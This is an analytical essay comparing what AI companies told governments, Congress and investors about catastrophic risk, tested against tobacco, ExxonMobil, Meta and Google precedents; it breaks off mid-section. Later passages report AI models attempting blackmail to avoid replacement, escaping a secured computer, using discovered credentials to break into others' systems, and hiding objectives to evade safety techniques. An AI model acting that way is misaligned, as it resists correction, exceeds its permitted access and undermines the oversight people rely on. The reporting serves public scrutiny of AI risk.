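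A phrase that Philip Morris repeated is better evidence of legal drafting. William Campbell, who ran the company, testified in 1994 that it did not "manipulate" or independently "control" the nicotine in its products. Two years later Farone, its former director of applied research, explained to the FDA how cigarette makers controlled nicotine through the tobacco blend, the filter and the paper. In 2002 the Justice Department asked Philip Morris to admit that it could alter the amount of nicotine. The company denied that it "independently 'controls'" the nicotine content, using the same odd adverb Campbell had used eight years earlier. The House Committee on Government Reform's *Tobacco Industry Statements in the Department of Justice Lawsuit* (2002) records these answers. Democratic staff wrote it for Henry Waxman, who had chaired the 1994 hearing, so it is not a neutral source.

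The same staff found a gap at Philip Morris that looks much like the softening at AI companies. On its website, the company told readers that public health officials had concluded that secondhand smoke causes disease or raises the risk of it, and linked to their views. In its court filings, it replied that secondhand smoke "has not been shown to cause the development of disease". The filings were milder about the risk than the website, and the lawsuit is an obvious explanation.

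But these were answers to an opponent's questions in a case the company was trying to win. Admissions in such answers normally bind the defendant for the rest of the case, unlike a sentence in a consultation submission. The five companies also answered differently, though all were defendants in the same suit under the same rules. Only Philip Morris accepted without qualification that smoking causes disease, and only Brown & Williamson admitted that nicotine can be addictive. The law therefore left them a fair amount of choice in how to answer.

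### ExxonMobil's research and advertisements

ExxonMobil was franker in its technical work than in its messages to the public. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 of the company's documents: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like opinion pieces) in *The New York Times*. They coded each document's position on whether global warming is real and caused by humans, whether it is serious and whether it can be solved. A document could acknowledge each point, doubt it, do both or take no position.

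| Type of document | Acknowledged that warming is real and human-caused |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 83% |
| Internal documents | 80% |
| Advertorials | 12% |

These figures account for reasonable scientific doubt. Eighty-one percent of the advertorials expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes also looked for mentions of "stranded assets", oil and gas reserves that climate policy might prevent a company from ever selling. They found mentions in 24 documents of various types but in none of the advertorials. They concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

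Fear of making legal admissions does not explain this pattern well. A plaintiff can quote a journal article as easily as an advertisement, and the articles were public, carefully worded and signed by the company's own scientists. A legal department trying to keep evidence of what the company knew out of court would have tried to stop the articles first.

A political motive fits Mobil's public statements better than fear of liability does. Governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, when Mobil told newspaper readers in 1997 that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". AI companies seem to show the reverse pattern, since their leaders are often franker in public than the companies are in filings. In both cases, the milder statements were the ones closest to a policy decision. But Supran and Oreskes coded what the documents said, not why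 anyone wrote them, so the political motive is also an inference.

ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public about climate change. In 2015 it called similar press reports "deliberately cherry-picked" and told people to "read the documents", according to Harvard University's op-ed *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*. In the op-ed, the two researchers said they had done so. ExxonMobil called their study "inaccurate and preposterous". Its most serious objection, made in a published comment on the paper, was that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Many of the advertorials were Mobil's while much of the research was Exxon's, so a difference between the advertorials and the research isn't evidence that either company contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, analysed more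 documents in response and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

In 2019, New York's attorney general took a narrower claim to trial, accusing ExxonMobil of telling investors that it used one estimate of the future cost of carbon rules while using lower figures in its own planning. The state lost, even though the securities law it relied on didn't require proof of intent. Justice Barry Ostrager found that the state had not shown any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. He stressed that he was deciding a securities case, not a climate one, and he didn't rule on whether the advertorials were misleading. A difference between internal figures and public statements can therefore bring a company years of litigation without making it liable.

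### Meta's research on teenagers

The evidence about Meta is much more recent, and Meta also develops AI. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had screened, and sometimes blocked, research into harm to children using its virtual-reality products. Meta called this a false narrative built on selected examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects such as youth safety since the start of 2022.

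A month later, a judge described similar advice in a different part of Meta. The District of Columbia had sued the company in 2023 over harm to teenagers. Meta had handed over four documents, then demanded them back as privileged. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of federal suits on the same subject. Judge Yvonne Williams read and summarised them in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

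In two of the documents, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. In the third, they discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits. The fourth described legal advice on a presentation about harmful content that researchers planned to give executives. Williams wrote that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove," "block," "limit" and "update" their work specifically to limit Meta's potential liability.

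Williams ordered Meta to produce the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that further a crime, a fraud or comparable misconduct. She found only probable cause, and said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had committed misconduct. The documents are researchers' accounts of what lawyers told them, although she noted that Meta didn't dispute their accuracy. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That denial doesn't cover studies that lawyers stopped or changed before they produced findings.

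Other judges have been less sure that the advice was improper. In January 2026 a federal judge in California held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In July the District's appeal court refused to overturn Williams's order, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Case Updates*, 2026). That is a demanding standard for Meta to meet, so the refusal doesn't mean that the appeal judges agreed with her.

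The Chamber and other business groups sided with Meta. Their *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a 2023 article for company lawyers, *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Advice to write carefully is evidently common enough that people publish guides to it. The dispute is over when following that advice becomes hiding evidence.

None of the four documents concerns a statement to a government. In a brief made public in November 2025, plaintiffs in the federal suits come closest to linking internal research to such a statement. They allege that Meta stopped a 2020 study after finding that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious, and later told Congress it could not quantify harm to teenage girls. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

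If the plaintiffs are right, a company that keeps evidence of harm out of its internal records can end up telling the government less, even if no lawyer edits its statements. A policy team can sincerely write that the company has no evidence of harm if somebody cancelled the study that would have produced it. This could happen at an AI company with a specific hazard in a specific model, but it could hardly happen with the general risk of catastrophe.

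### Google's "Communicate with Care"

Google's lawyers tried to stop employees from writing statements that could hurt the company in court. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in internet search, and his opinion describes a training course called "Communicate with Care". Google taught employees to avoid terms that antitrust lawyers look for, such as "market share", and to include lawyers in written discussions of sensitive subjects, which can help a company claim legal privilege. Google also set internal chats to delete after 24 hours by default, and kept that default for years after it should have started preserving evidence.

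Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail for regulators and litigants. He thought Google's training of its employees had worked, because the case lacked the blunt emails that had hurt Microsoft in its antitrust trial a generation earlier. He declined to punish Google for failing to preserve chats, since it had lost on the main question anyway, but he warned that it might be punished in a future case.

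This is clear evidence that legal exposure changed how people wrote inside Google. But the exposure came from antitrust law, where words about crushing a competitor can help to prove the case. Mehta's opinion doesn't show that the training made Google's submissions to governments any milder. Because of the training, future plaintiffs may find little about AI in Google's files, and they could infer less from a lack of alarming emails there than at a company whose staff write freely.

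### Which companies leave an archive

Evidence about internal records is much stronger than evidence about filings in these histories.

| Company | Fear of liability in the documents | Internal records | Statements to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies | Explicit, often beside fear of regulation | Lawyers blocked research and tried to keep results from plaintiffs | False or evasive, with signs of legal drafting |
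| ExxonMobil | Not something the 2017 study tested | Mostly frank about the cause of warming | Not something the 2017 study compared |
| Meta | Researchers' accounts of lawyers' warnings | Advice to remove, block or change research | A disputed allegation about what it told Congress |
| Google | Training designed with antitrust cases in mind | Guarded wording and deleted chats | No effect shown |

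Even this evidence comes from an unusual set of companies. Most of the archives exist because of lawsuits. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry made tens of millions of pages public, and the European Environment Agency notes that such insight "is not available for most corporate sectors". A few documents became public in other ways. The Brown & Williamson documents behind *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) came from an anonymous source, from Congress and from a former BAT officer's private papers. Leaks are also selective, since people rarely leak a file to show that a company behaved well.

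Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that fear of lawsuits shapes what 10 of 100 companies tell governments. If courts open the files of half of those 10 but only 5% of the other 90, outsiders get about ten archives, and legal fear explains the filings in roughly half of them. Someone who read only those archives would think the problem was about five times as common as it is.

Plaintiffs' lawyers add to this bias by looking for papers that help to prove knowledge or concealment. A memo that links silence to lawsuits makes a good exhibit, but they may leave out a much less useful one in which a lobbyist suggests dropping a paragraph because a senator would dislike it.

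The archives are also biased in the other direction, because privilege hides much of what lawyers advise and some companies destroy the rest. Philip Morris paid a $2.75 million fine after eleven of its executives and officers broke an order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. So the archives probably exaggerate how common legal fear is among companies in general, but understate what lawyers did at the companies that had the most to fear.

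## What AI companies told governments in writing, 2023 to 2026

Most AI company submissions to government consultations are public, though the drafts and the lawyers' comments on them stay private. The finished documents still allow a fairly good test of the liability explanation, because a company that answers two consultations in the same country writes both answers under much the same legal rules.

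The US government has held two large consultations on AI. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the commerce department, opened one on AI accountability, asking how to assure outsiders that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy" (NTIA, 2023). In February 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what to put in President Trump's AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal research programme that published the replies, the plan was supposed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and spare companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements.

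OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered both requests. Answering was voluntary both times, the same law on false statements applied, and a plaintiff can quote either answer. So if a company wrote less about danger in 2025, the legal form of the document doesn't explain the change. Greater legal exposure could explain it, since these companies had many more users by then.

### Five submissions compared

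OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) and Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) both date from June 2023. Anthropic (2025) sent its Action Plan submission on 6 March 2025. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's submission on 13 March, the same date as Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

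| Submission | Extinction or loss of control | Biological or cyber misuse | Danger in the company's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2023 | Indirectly: risks grow if a model is "not properly aligned with human values" | Neither; only "significant risks to public safety" | Nothing specific, but it refers to its published safety reports |
| Anthropic, June 2023 | Yes: mentions "existential risks" and models that spread by themselves | Yes: tests of whether models can design weapons or "launch offensive cyberattacks" | Yes: tests whether its model can "survive and spread", without giving a result |
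| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | No | In one clause: "(e.g., cyber, CBRN)" | No |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Indirectly: "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models" | Yes: "biological weapon and cybersecurity risks" | Yes: "concerning improvements" in helping with biological weapons |
| Google, March 2025 | No | As subjects for government testing: "CBRN issues, and cybersecurity threats" | No |

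The table leaves out Google's 2023 comment because Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* (2023) and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability* focus more on Google's views about who should regulate AI than on its account of the dangers. Google opposed a single "Department of AI" and wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields, with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

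OpenAI changed the most. In 2023 it supported licensing for the most capable future models and noted that aviation, banking and drug manufacturing already have licences. It said little about what could go wrong, but it referred officials to its system card for GPT-4, a published safety report that discussed weapons, hacking and whether the model sought power. A lawyer who wanted to avoid linking the company to those subjects would be unlikely to leave that reference in.

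By March 2025 OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government and protection from state laws on the security of advanced models. Lehane wrote 15 pages and mentioned the dangers of those models in one clause. He wrote more about the dangers of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. He warned that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that the models were more likely to explain how to commit identity fraud.

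Anthropic became more specific about its own products. In 2023 it told NTIA that it had been working with an outside group to test whether its model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It mentioned existential risks only when describing that group's work, and it didn't report the results. In 2025 it reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development". The liability explanation predicts that companies will soften admissions about named products the most. But Anthropic had published this finding ten days earlier, so repeating it added little legal risk.

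Anthropic also adapted to its audience. It put the finding about biological weapons under the heading "Enhancing American National Security" and recommended testing foreign models as well as American ones. It raised loss of control only indirectly, by asking for a study of security requirements for models that act on their own.

Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" for too long. It still wanted the government to be able to test the most capable models in areas where officials have special expertise, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But it wanted the tests to be voluntary, and didn't say how its own models would do on them.

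### What the companies wrote about liability

Google and OpenAI asked the White House to limit AI companies' legal responsibility. Google argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". OpenAI wanted "liability protections", mainly exemption from state rules, for companies that joined its voluntary partnership.

These requests are the best evidence in the submissions for the liability explanation. A company can much more easily blame a user for misuse that was hard to foresee, so its lawyer wouldn't want the same letter to explain that its models are getting better at helping people make weapons. A lobbyist would probably cut that sentence too, because it makes the request harder to grant. Both could be wrong about this. The American nuclear industry got its 1957 liability cap partly because it was widely accepted that an accident could be ruinous.

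Anthropic had taken a different view of liability in 2023. It told NTIA that making developers solely responsible for every harm could hold back progress, but suggested that carefully designed liability for failing to evaluate and disclose risks might discourage companies from "hiding or downplaying" their systems' weaknesses.

Anthropic and OpenAI also announced their 2025 submissions on their websites, so we can compare the wording. Anthropic was slightly more cautious in its submission. On its website it expected that powerful AI "will emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027, while in the submission it anticipated only that such systems "could emerge" as soon as then. OpenAI was more cautious on its website. It wrote to the White House about people's freedom to benefit from "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, but changed this to "AI as it advances" on its website. Anthropic's hedge is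 the sort of edit a careful lawyer makes, but it concerns a forecast, and the studies of investor lawsuits would lead us to expect companies to hedge forecasts.

### Ten thousand answers to the White House

Three companies may not represent the industry. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), studies all 10,068 published responses to the Action Plan request and examines 45 of them closely. Of those 45, 16 came from large technology companies, 5 from smaller ones, 4 from venture capital investors and 6 from industry associations. The other 14 came from universities, advocacy groups, think tanks and companies outside the technology sector.

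Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, sorted the full set of responses and discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. It labelled each of the remaining 9,583 with up to two of six "worldviews". For example, an accelerationist wants speed and light regulation, a safety advocate wants protection against long-term and catastrophic risks, and a national security hawk treats AI as a strategic asset.

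Carvão and colleagues concluded that advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from the industry's responses, with Anthropic "a notable exception". They classed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists. Microsoft and IBM wrote more about trust and documentation, probably because their business customers care about both. Almost all the companies expressed concern about China, as Just Security also found when it compared the submissions. All these companies wrote under the same legal rules, so the rules alone can't explain why they emphasised different things.

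Classifying responses with a language model is a rather weak way to answer this question. Before the full run, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on the type of institution about 99% of the time and on worldview about 85%. If each response has one correct classification, at least one model was wrong wherever they disagreed, so their error rates on worldview averaged at least about 7.5%. They may also have made the same mistakes where they agreed. Carvão and colleagues then improved the instructions and corrected a few errors by hand, but they did not report checking the results against labels that people had assigned independently.

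The instructions probably matter more than the error rate. Under them, the model had to treat a comment that stressed American leadership in international competition as the work of a national security hawk. They also listed "containment" as a typical phrase of both hawks and safety advocates. A company that warned about biological weapons in the language of national security, as Anthropic did, could easily be classified as a hawk. In the close reading, Carvão and colleagues put Anthropic in both groups, and they counted Intel as a safety advocate largely because it promoted secure hardware. The full dataset may therefore understate how much companies wrote about catastrophic misuse.

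The close reading is more useful here, though it has flaws. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of a single advanced model could "collapse the export control regime", but on the page they cite, Anthropic wrote "significantly harm". They also compared companies with civil society rather than with the companies' own executives, so they measured how much companies wrote about safety, not how much they softened their warnings.

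Companies can also raise risks through a joint body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and the Forum sent the White House its own response a day after OpenAI and Google sent theirs (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). It described its purpose as developing ways to manage "the most significant national security and public safety risks" of advanced AI. A lawyer worried about liability would favor this arrangement, since a plaintiff would struggle to attribute the Forum's general warning to one member. A policy team would have as much reason to favor it, because the Forum can raise the unwelcome subject of risk while the company writes about energy and China.

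### Too many changes at once

Between June 2023 and March 2025, a new president took office, the government asked a different question, and OpenAI gained hundreds of millions of users. Any of these changes could explain why OpenAI wrote less about danger, and two documents from one company aren't enough to separate their effects.

The political explanation fits the wording well. Lehane opened with a quotation from Trump and soon added one from Vice President Vance. Google also quoted Vance. It complained about the attention paid to risk, then said this was "beginning to shift under the new Administration", so its policy staff had clearly noticed what the new government wanted to hear.

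What companies write about risk also depends on what the government asks. In 2023 NTIA asked how to show that AI is safe, and in 2024 it asked about "dual-use" models, which can serve military or harmful purposes as well as ordinary ones. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) called the second inquiry "timely and important". In 2025 the White House asked how to stay dominant, which gave companies little reason to discuss extinction. But Anthropic answered the same question and still reported that its model was getting better at helping with biological weapons, so companies had considerable choice about which risks to mention.

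Authorship is harder to judge. Lehane's submission reads like the work of a political strategist, but it also repeats, almost word for word, parts of an optimistic essay Altman had published the month before, so the policy team was not toning down what Altman was writing at the time. Anthropic likewise borrowed the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Amodei's essay on the benefits of AI.

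OpenAI wrote to the same White House office again in October 2025. The office had asked which federal rules were holding AI back, and Lehane (2025) wrote mostly about electricity. He said China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States had added 51, and he proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. He also noted that OpenAI's weekly users had doubled since March, to more than 800 million. A company asked about burdensome rules would write about permits and power lines whether or not it feared lawsuits, though a supporter of the liability explanation could point out that more users means more potential plaintiffs.

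Google's position in 2026 is a bit more informative, because the government had become more interested in testing while Google's legal exposure had not shrunk since March 2025, when the company asked for voluntary tests. In July 2026, Owen Larter, a policy director at Google DeepMind, said the leading companies were "in agreement" that models need rigorous testing before release. He hoped the Trump administration's work on an executive order would produce a "durable framework" for that testing, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Hassabis had just proposed a more systematic form of regulation, paid for by the industry and answerable to the US government. These statements support the political explanation only modestly, because they were remarks to journalists about policy and described no particular danger.

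Three companies are also too few to establish a pattern. If each had decided by coin toss in March 2025 whether to mention dangers in its own models, there would have been a three in eight chance that exactly one did. A larger study is feasible, since NTIA (2023) received roughly 1,447 comments and many organisations probably answered both consultations. Even then, the finished documents wouldn't show who left a danger out.

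### Statements a few weeks or months apart

Comparing documents from the same few weeks avoids some of these problems, because neither politics nor legal exposure usually changes much in that time.

On 30 May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI sent its comment to NTIA 13 days later and didn't mention extinction. The most likely reason is that NTIA had asked about audits and other ways to hold companies accountable, and OpenAI answered that question. Fear of liability doesn't explain the omission, because plaintiffs could quote the signed statement instead. Hostility to regulation doesn't explain it either, since OpenAI was asking the Biden administration to consider licences for its own industry.

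The British government asked a different question before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, when it invited leading companies to set out their safety policies for the most advanced models. OpenAI's answer discussed catastrophic risks and superintelligence, neither of which it had mentioned to NTIA in June. A plaintiff in California can use both documents, so if OpenAI's lawyers had feared liability, they would have had as much reason to keep such language out of the British letter as the American one.

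Google DeepMind opened its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) more gently. It wrote that it needed to develop AI "thoughtfully and responsibly" and gave examples of benefits, such as detecting breast cancer and forecasting floods. So the British question didn't lead every company to start with danger, even though the summit was about safety.

### Testimony to Congress

Testifying to Congress is at least as legally risky as submitting a response to a consultation, because perjury law applies to sworn witnesses and plaintiffs can quote both. If fear of liability made companies say less about risk in filings, their executives should be at least as guarded in front of senators as the companies are in letters to agencies.

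Altman's prepared testimony of 16 May 2023, to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, was much like the comment OpenAI sent NTIA four weeks later. He described the company's safety testing, proposed licensing or registration for the most capable models, and said the benefits of OpenAI's tools so far vastly outweighed the risks. He became franker during the hearing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had never named his worst fear. Altman then said he most feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

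He said this under oath, and his company's lawyers could not edit it. That fits the idea that lawyers soften written statements, and it fits equally well with the idea that people discuss a danger when asked about it. An executive who feared making a legal admission could also have given a much blander answer.

Amodei went further in his written testimony to the same subcommittee in July 2023, warning of "extraordinarily grave threats" to US national security within two or three years. He described a study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts, who found that existing AI tools could fill in some of the steps needed to misuse biology, though incompletely and unreliably. He expected later systems to fill in many more. The liability explanation predicts that an executive would avoid making such written statements about research on his own company's technology.

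OpenAI had more to lose than Anthropic that summer. Millions of people were using ChatGPT, while Anthropic had opened its chatbot to the general public only two weeks before Amodei testified. That could explain some of the difference between the two men. But Anthropic was still the franker company in March 2025, and had become more specific about its own models, even though it also had plenty to lose by then. It described itself to the White House that month as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the country, with products serving millions of Americans.

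### Published safety reports

The best comparison is between OpenAI's Action Plan submission and a safety report it published 16 days earlier. That report, released on 25 February 2025, was the system card for deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports. In it, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The 15-page submission to the White House mentioned the subject only as "CBRN", in brackets.

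Leaving the finding out of the submission did very little to protect the company in court, because a plaintiff can download the system card just as easily and would find it much more useful. Anthropic was in nearly the same position. It had a recent safety report that described a biological danger, and it included the finding in its submission with a footnote to the report.

Later reports contain even more that plaintiffs could quote. In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional company and learned that an engineer planned to replace it. The model also had access to emails showing that the engineer was having an affair. In one version of the test, it tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs. Anthropic thus identified the model, the misconduct and how often it occurred in testing, which is roughly the evidence a plaintiff's expert would need.

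Google has been slower to publish. Its March 2025 submission to the White House described model cards, which are short public reports on a model's tests and limits, as "already an industry norm". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro twelve days later and published its model card about three weeks after the release. But in August 2025 Google reported that another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The March submission had contained nothing that specific about a Google model.

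Reports from 2026 are a less clean comparison because California's SB 53 now requires them, but they are still very detailed. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a tester had told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured computer, and that it escaped and emailed the tester to prove it. The law requires developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but not to include an account like this.

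A defender of the liability explanation can reply that a safety report also helps the defence, as a warning and a record of precautions. A lawyer might reasonably approve a frank report but cut the same finding from a letter to the White House, where it would do little to help the defence. This reply has some merit, because a letter signed by a vice president could also help a plaintiff prove that senior managers, and not just the researchers who ran the test, knew about the result.

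But once the report is public, repeating one of its sentences adds little legal risk. In March 2025 OpenAI had a fairly strong political reason to leave the finding out, since it was asking a government that disliked regulation to override state safety laws. Anthropic faced much the same legal risk that month, but it kept the sentence about biological weapons in.

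## What AI companies told investors in securities filings

A company can leave a danger out of a letter to the White House without breaking any rule, but investors who lose money can sue over a warning missing from an S-1 without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. Anthropic's S-1, public since 26 October 2026, is therefore the best single test of the liability explanation. Lawyers will have reviewed every page. The cover lists 14 people to receive copies of correspondence, some at two outside law firms and the rest at Anthropic's own address. If fear of liability makes companies say less about catastrophic risk, Anthropic should say less about it here than in almost any of its other documents.

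Fear of legal liability doesn't explain why AI companies say less about risk in formal filings. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In its March 2025 submission to the White House, the company had raised loss of control only indirectly and hadn't mentioned extinction.

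### What Anthropic admitted

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quote or summarise many more of the warnings. The table lists the main ones. "Alignment" here means how well a model's aims match what its developers intended.

| Danger | What Anthropic told investors | Which systems |
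|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Advanced AI could pose it, particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or give it a lot of autonomy | Advanced AI in general |
| Harm without human control | Increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | AI systems in general |
| Misbehaviour inside the company | Misaligned models could undermine Anthropic's code and research, or slip flaws into the training of later models | Anthropic's own |
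| Poorer measurement of alignment | Models have got better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure alignment | Anthropic's own |
| Resisting shutdown | Models have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, including attempts to avoid being shut down | AI models in general, including Anthropic's |
| Break-ins during tests | Four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems | Anthropic's own |

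The incidents in the last row would interest an injury lawyer most. Mills reports that in one of them, a model used a password it had discovered to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That wording is careful, because a statement about what Anthropic found is much easier to defend in court than a claim that its models don't do these things.

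If fear of liability were the explanation, we would expect companies to soften statements about their own products most. Anthropic did roughly the opposite. It described failures in its own models specifically, but discussed human extinction only briefly and in general terms.

Securities law can explain this. After the Alphabet ruling, a company that describes a past incident as only a possibility risks a suit from investors, so Anthropic had a strong reason to report the break-ins. It reported them even though the disclosure would help people suing over injuries prove that the company knew its models could get into other people's computers, so it evidently feared investor suits more.

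Anthropic also told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer could cover, and possibly more than the whole insurance industry could. In September Amodei had imagined a swarm of agents doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If such a swarm did $300 billion of damage and a court held Anthropic responsible for half, the company would owe $150 billion, more than the $131 billion Mowshowitz says it has on hand. A shareholder could worry about that liability without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

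### Candour as a risk factor

Anthropic also listed its public statements about AI risks as a danger to its business, telling investors that they "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). This comes close to stating the first mechanism, fear of admissions, in a company's own words. It shows that somebody who worked on the S-1 had thought about how plaintiffs could use executives' warnings.

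This doesn't show that anyone said less as a result. Lawyers add risk factors freely, because an extra warning has little downside and may defeat a later lawsuit. Amodei was still giving public warnings in September, months after the company sent the SEC its confidential draft.

The company was more concrete about politics. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) collects the main passages. Anthropic wrote that its public positions, policy advocacy and executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". It said this criticism could lead to investigations, selective application of rules, or worse outcomes in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic didn't name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel".

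The filing says that political criticism "has" come and may continue, but only that plaintiffs "may" use the statements. This difference in tense matters after the Alphabet ruling, and it suggests that by October candour had harmed Anthropic more in Washington than in court. Tense is slim evidence, though the drafter of an S-1 has to choose it carefully.

An investigation is also legal exposure, so the legal and political explanations overlap here. One way to separate them is to ask whether the same statement would be as risky under a different government. A plaintiff could use "we can't reliably stop our agents" under any president, but criticism from influential politicians, and any selective enforcement that follows, depends on who holds office. The passage Stanciuc quotes therefore mostly supports the political explanation. Even so, Anthropic told investors that it had backed political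 groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to keep doing so.

Anthropic's most expensive political fight is also poor evidence of how much warning about catastrophe hurts a company. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about contract terms, and it could have happened even if Anthropic had never mentioned extinction.

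### What Anthropic left vague

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went through Anthropic's S-1 closely and concluded that the company played down the danger "quite a lot". He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

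He is right about the grammar. In the sentence Ortutay quotes, the risk arises if advanced systems are "misused, replicated, weaponized" or allowed to run with a lot of autonomy. The sentence does not identify who would do these things or whose systems they are, so a reader would not learn from it that Anthropic is racing to build them.

The sentence also has no probability and no date, and Amodei has given both in public. He has put the chance of doom at 10% to 25%, and in September he gave 6 to 12 months for agents that could take over the internet. If P is the chance of catastrophe over ten years, and the danger is the same every year, the annual risk is

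1 − (1 − P)^(1/10).

Spread over ten years, a 10% chance is about 1% a year, and a 25% chance is nearly 3%. The ten years are an assumption, because Amodei didn't state a period for his range. Investors would ordinarily want to hear about a 1% to 3% annual chance that their shares become worthless.

A securities lawyer could reasonably argue that the number doesn't help investors choose between Anthropic and another company, since extinction would make all shares worthless. The estimate is also Amodei's own, and a board of directors may have no agreed figure to report. But neither reason covers smaller catastrophes. Many investors would survive a takeover of the internet and could sue over their losses, so a rough probability of that would be useful to them.

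Legal caution probably explains some of this vagueness. A number is easy to compare with what executives say elsewhere, and the Cooley partners advise companies to make fewer testable claims. Legal caution is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic would play down its willingness to pay for safety, which Mowshowitz also noticed. A lawyer defending the company against injury claims would want it to emphasize that willingness, since jurors are kinder to a company that gave up profits to protect people.

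A wish to sell shares fits the evidence better than fear of legal liability does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety spending were unclear and stressed that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and it claimed that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. It would voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. This is consistent with Amodei's September essay, but would reassure an investor much more than the essay would.

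However, companies can also have commercial reasons to stress risk. Ortutay points out that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its concern for safety, and that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point. A prospectus (the part of the S-1 that investors receive) without any alarming passages would have undercut that pitch.

### Whose risks?

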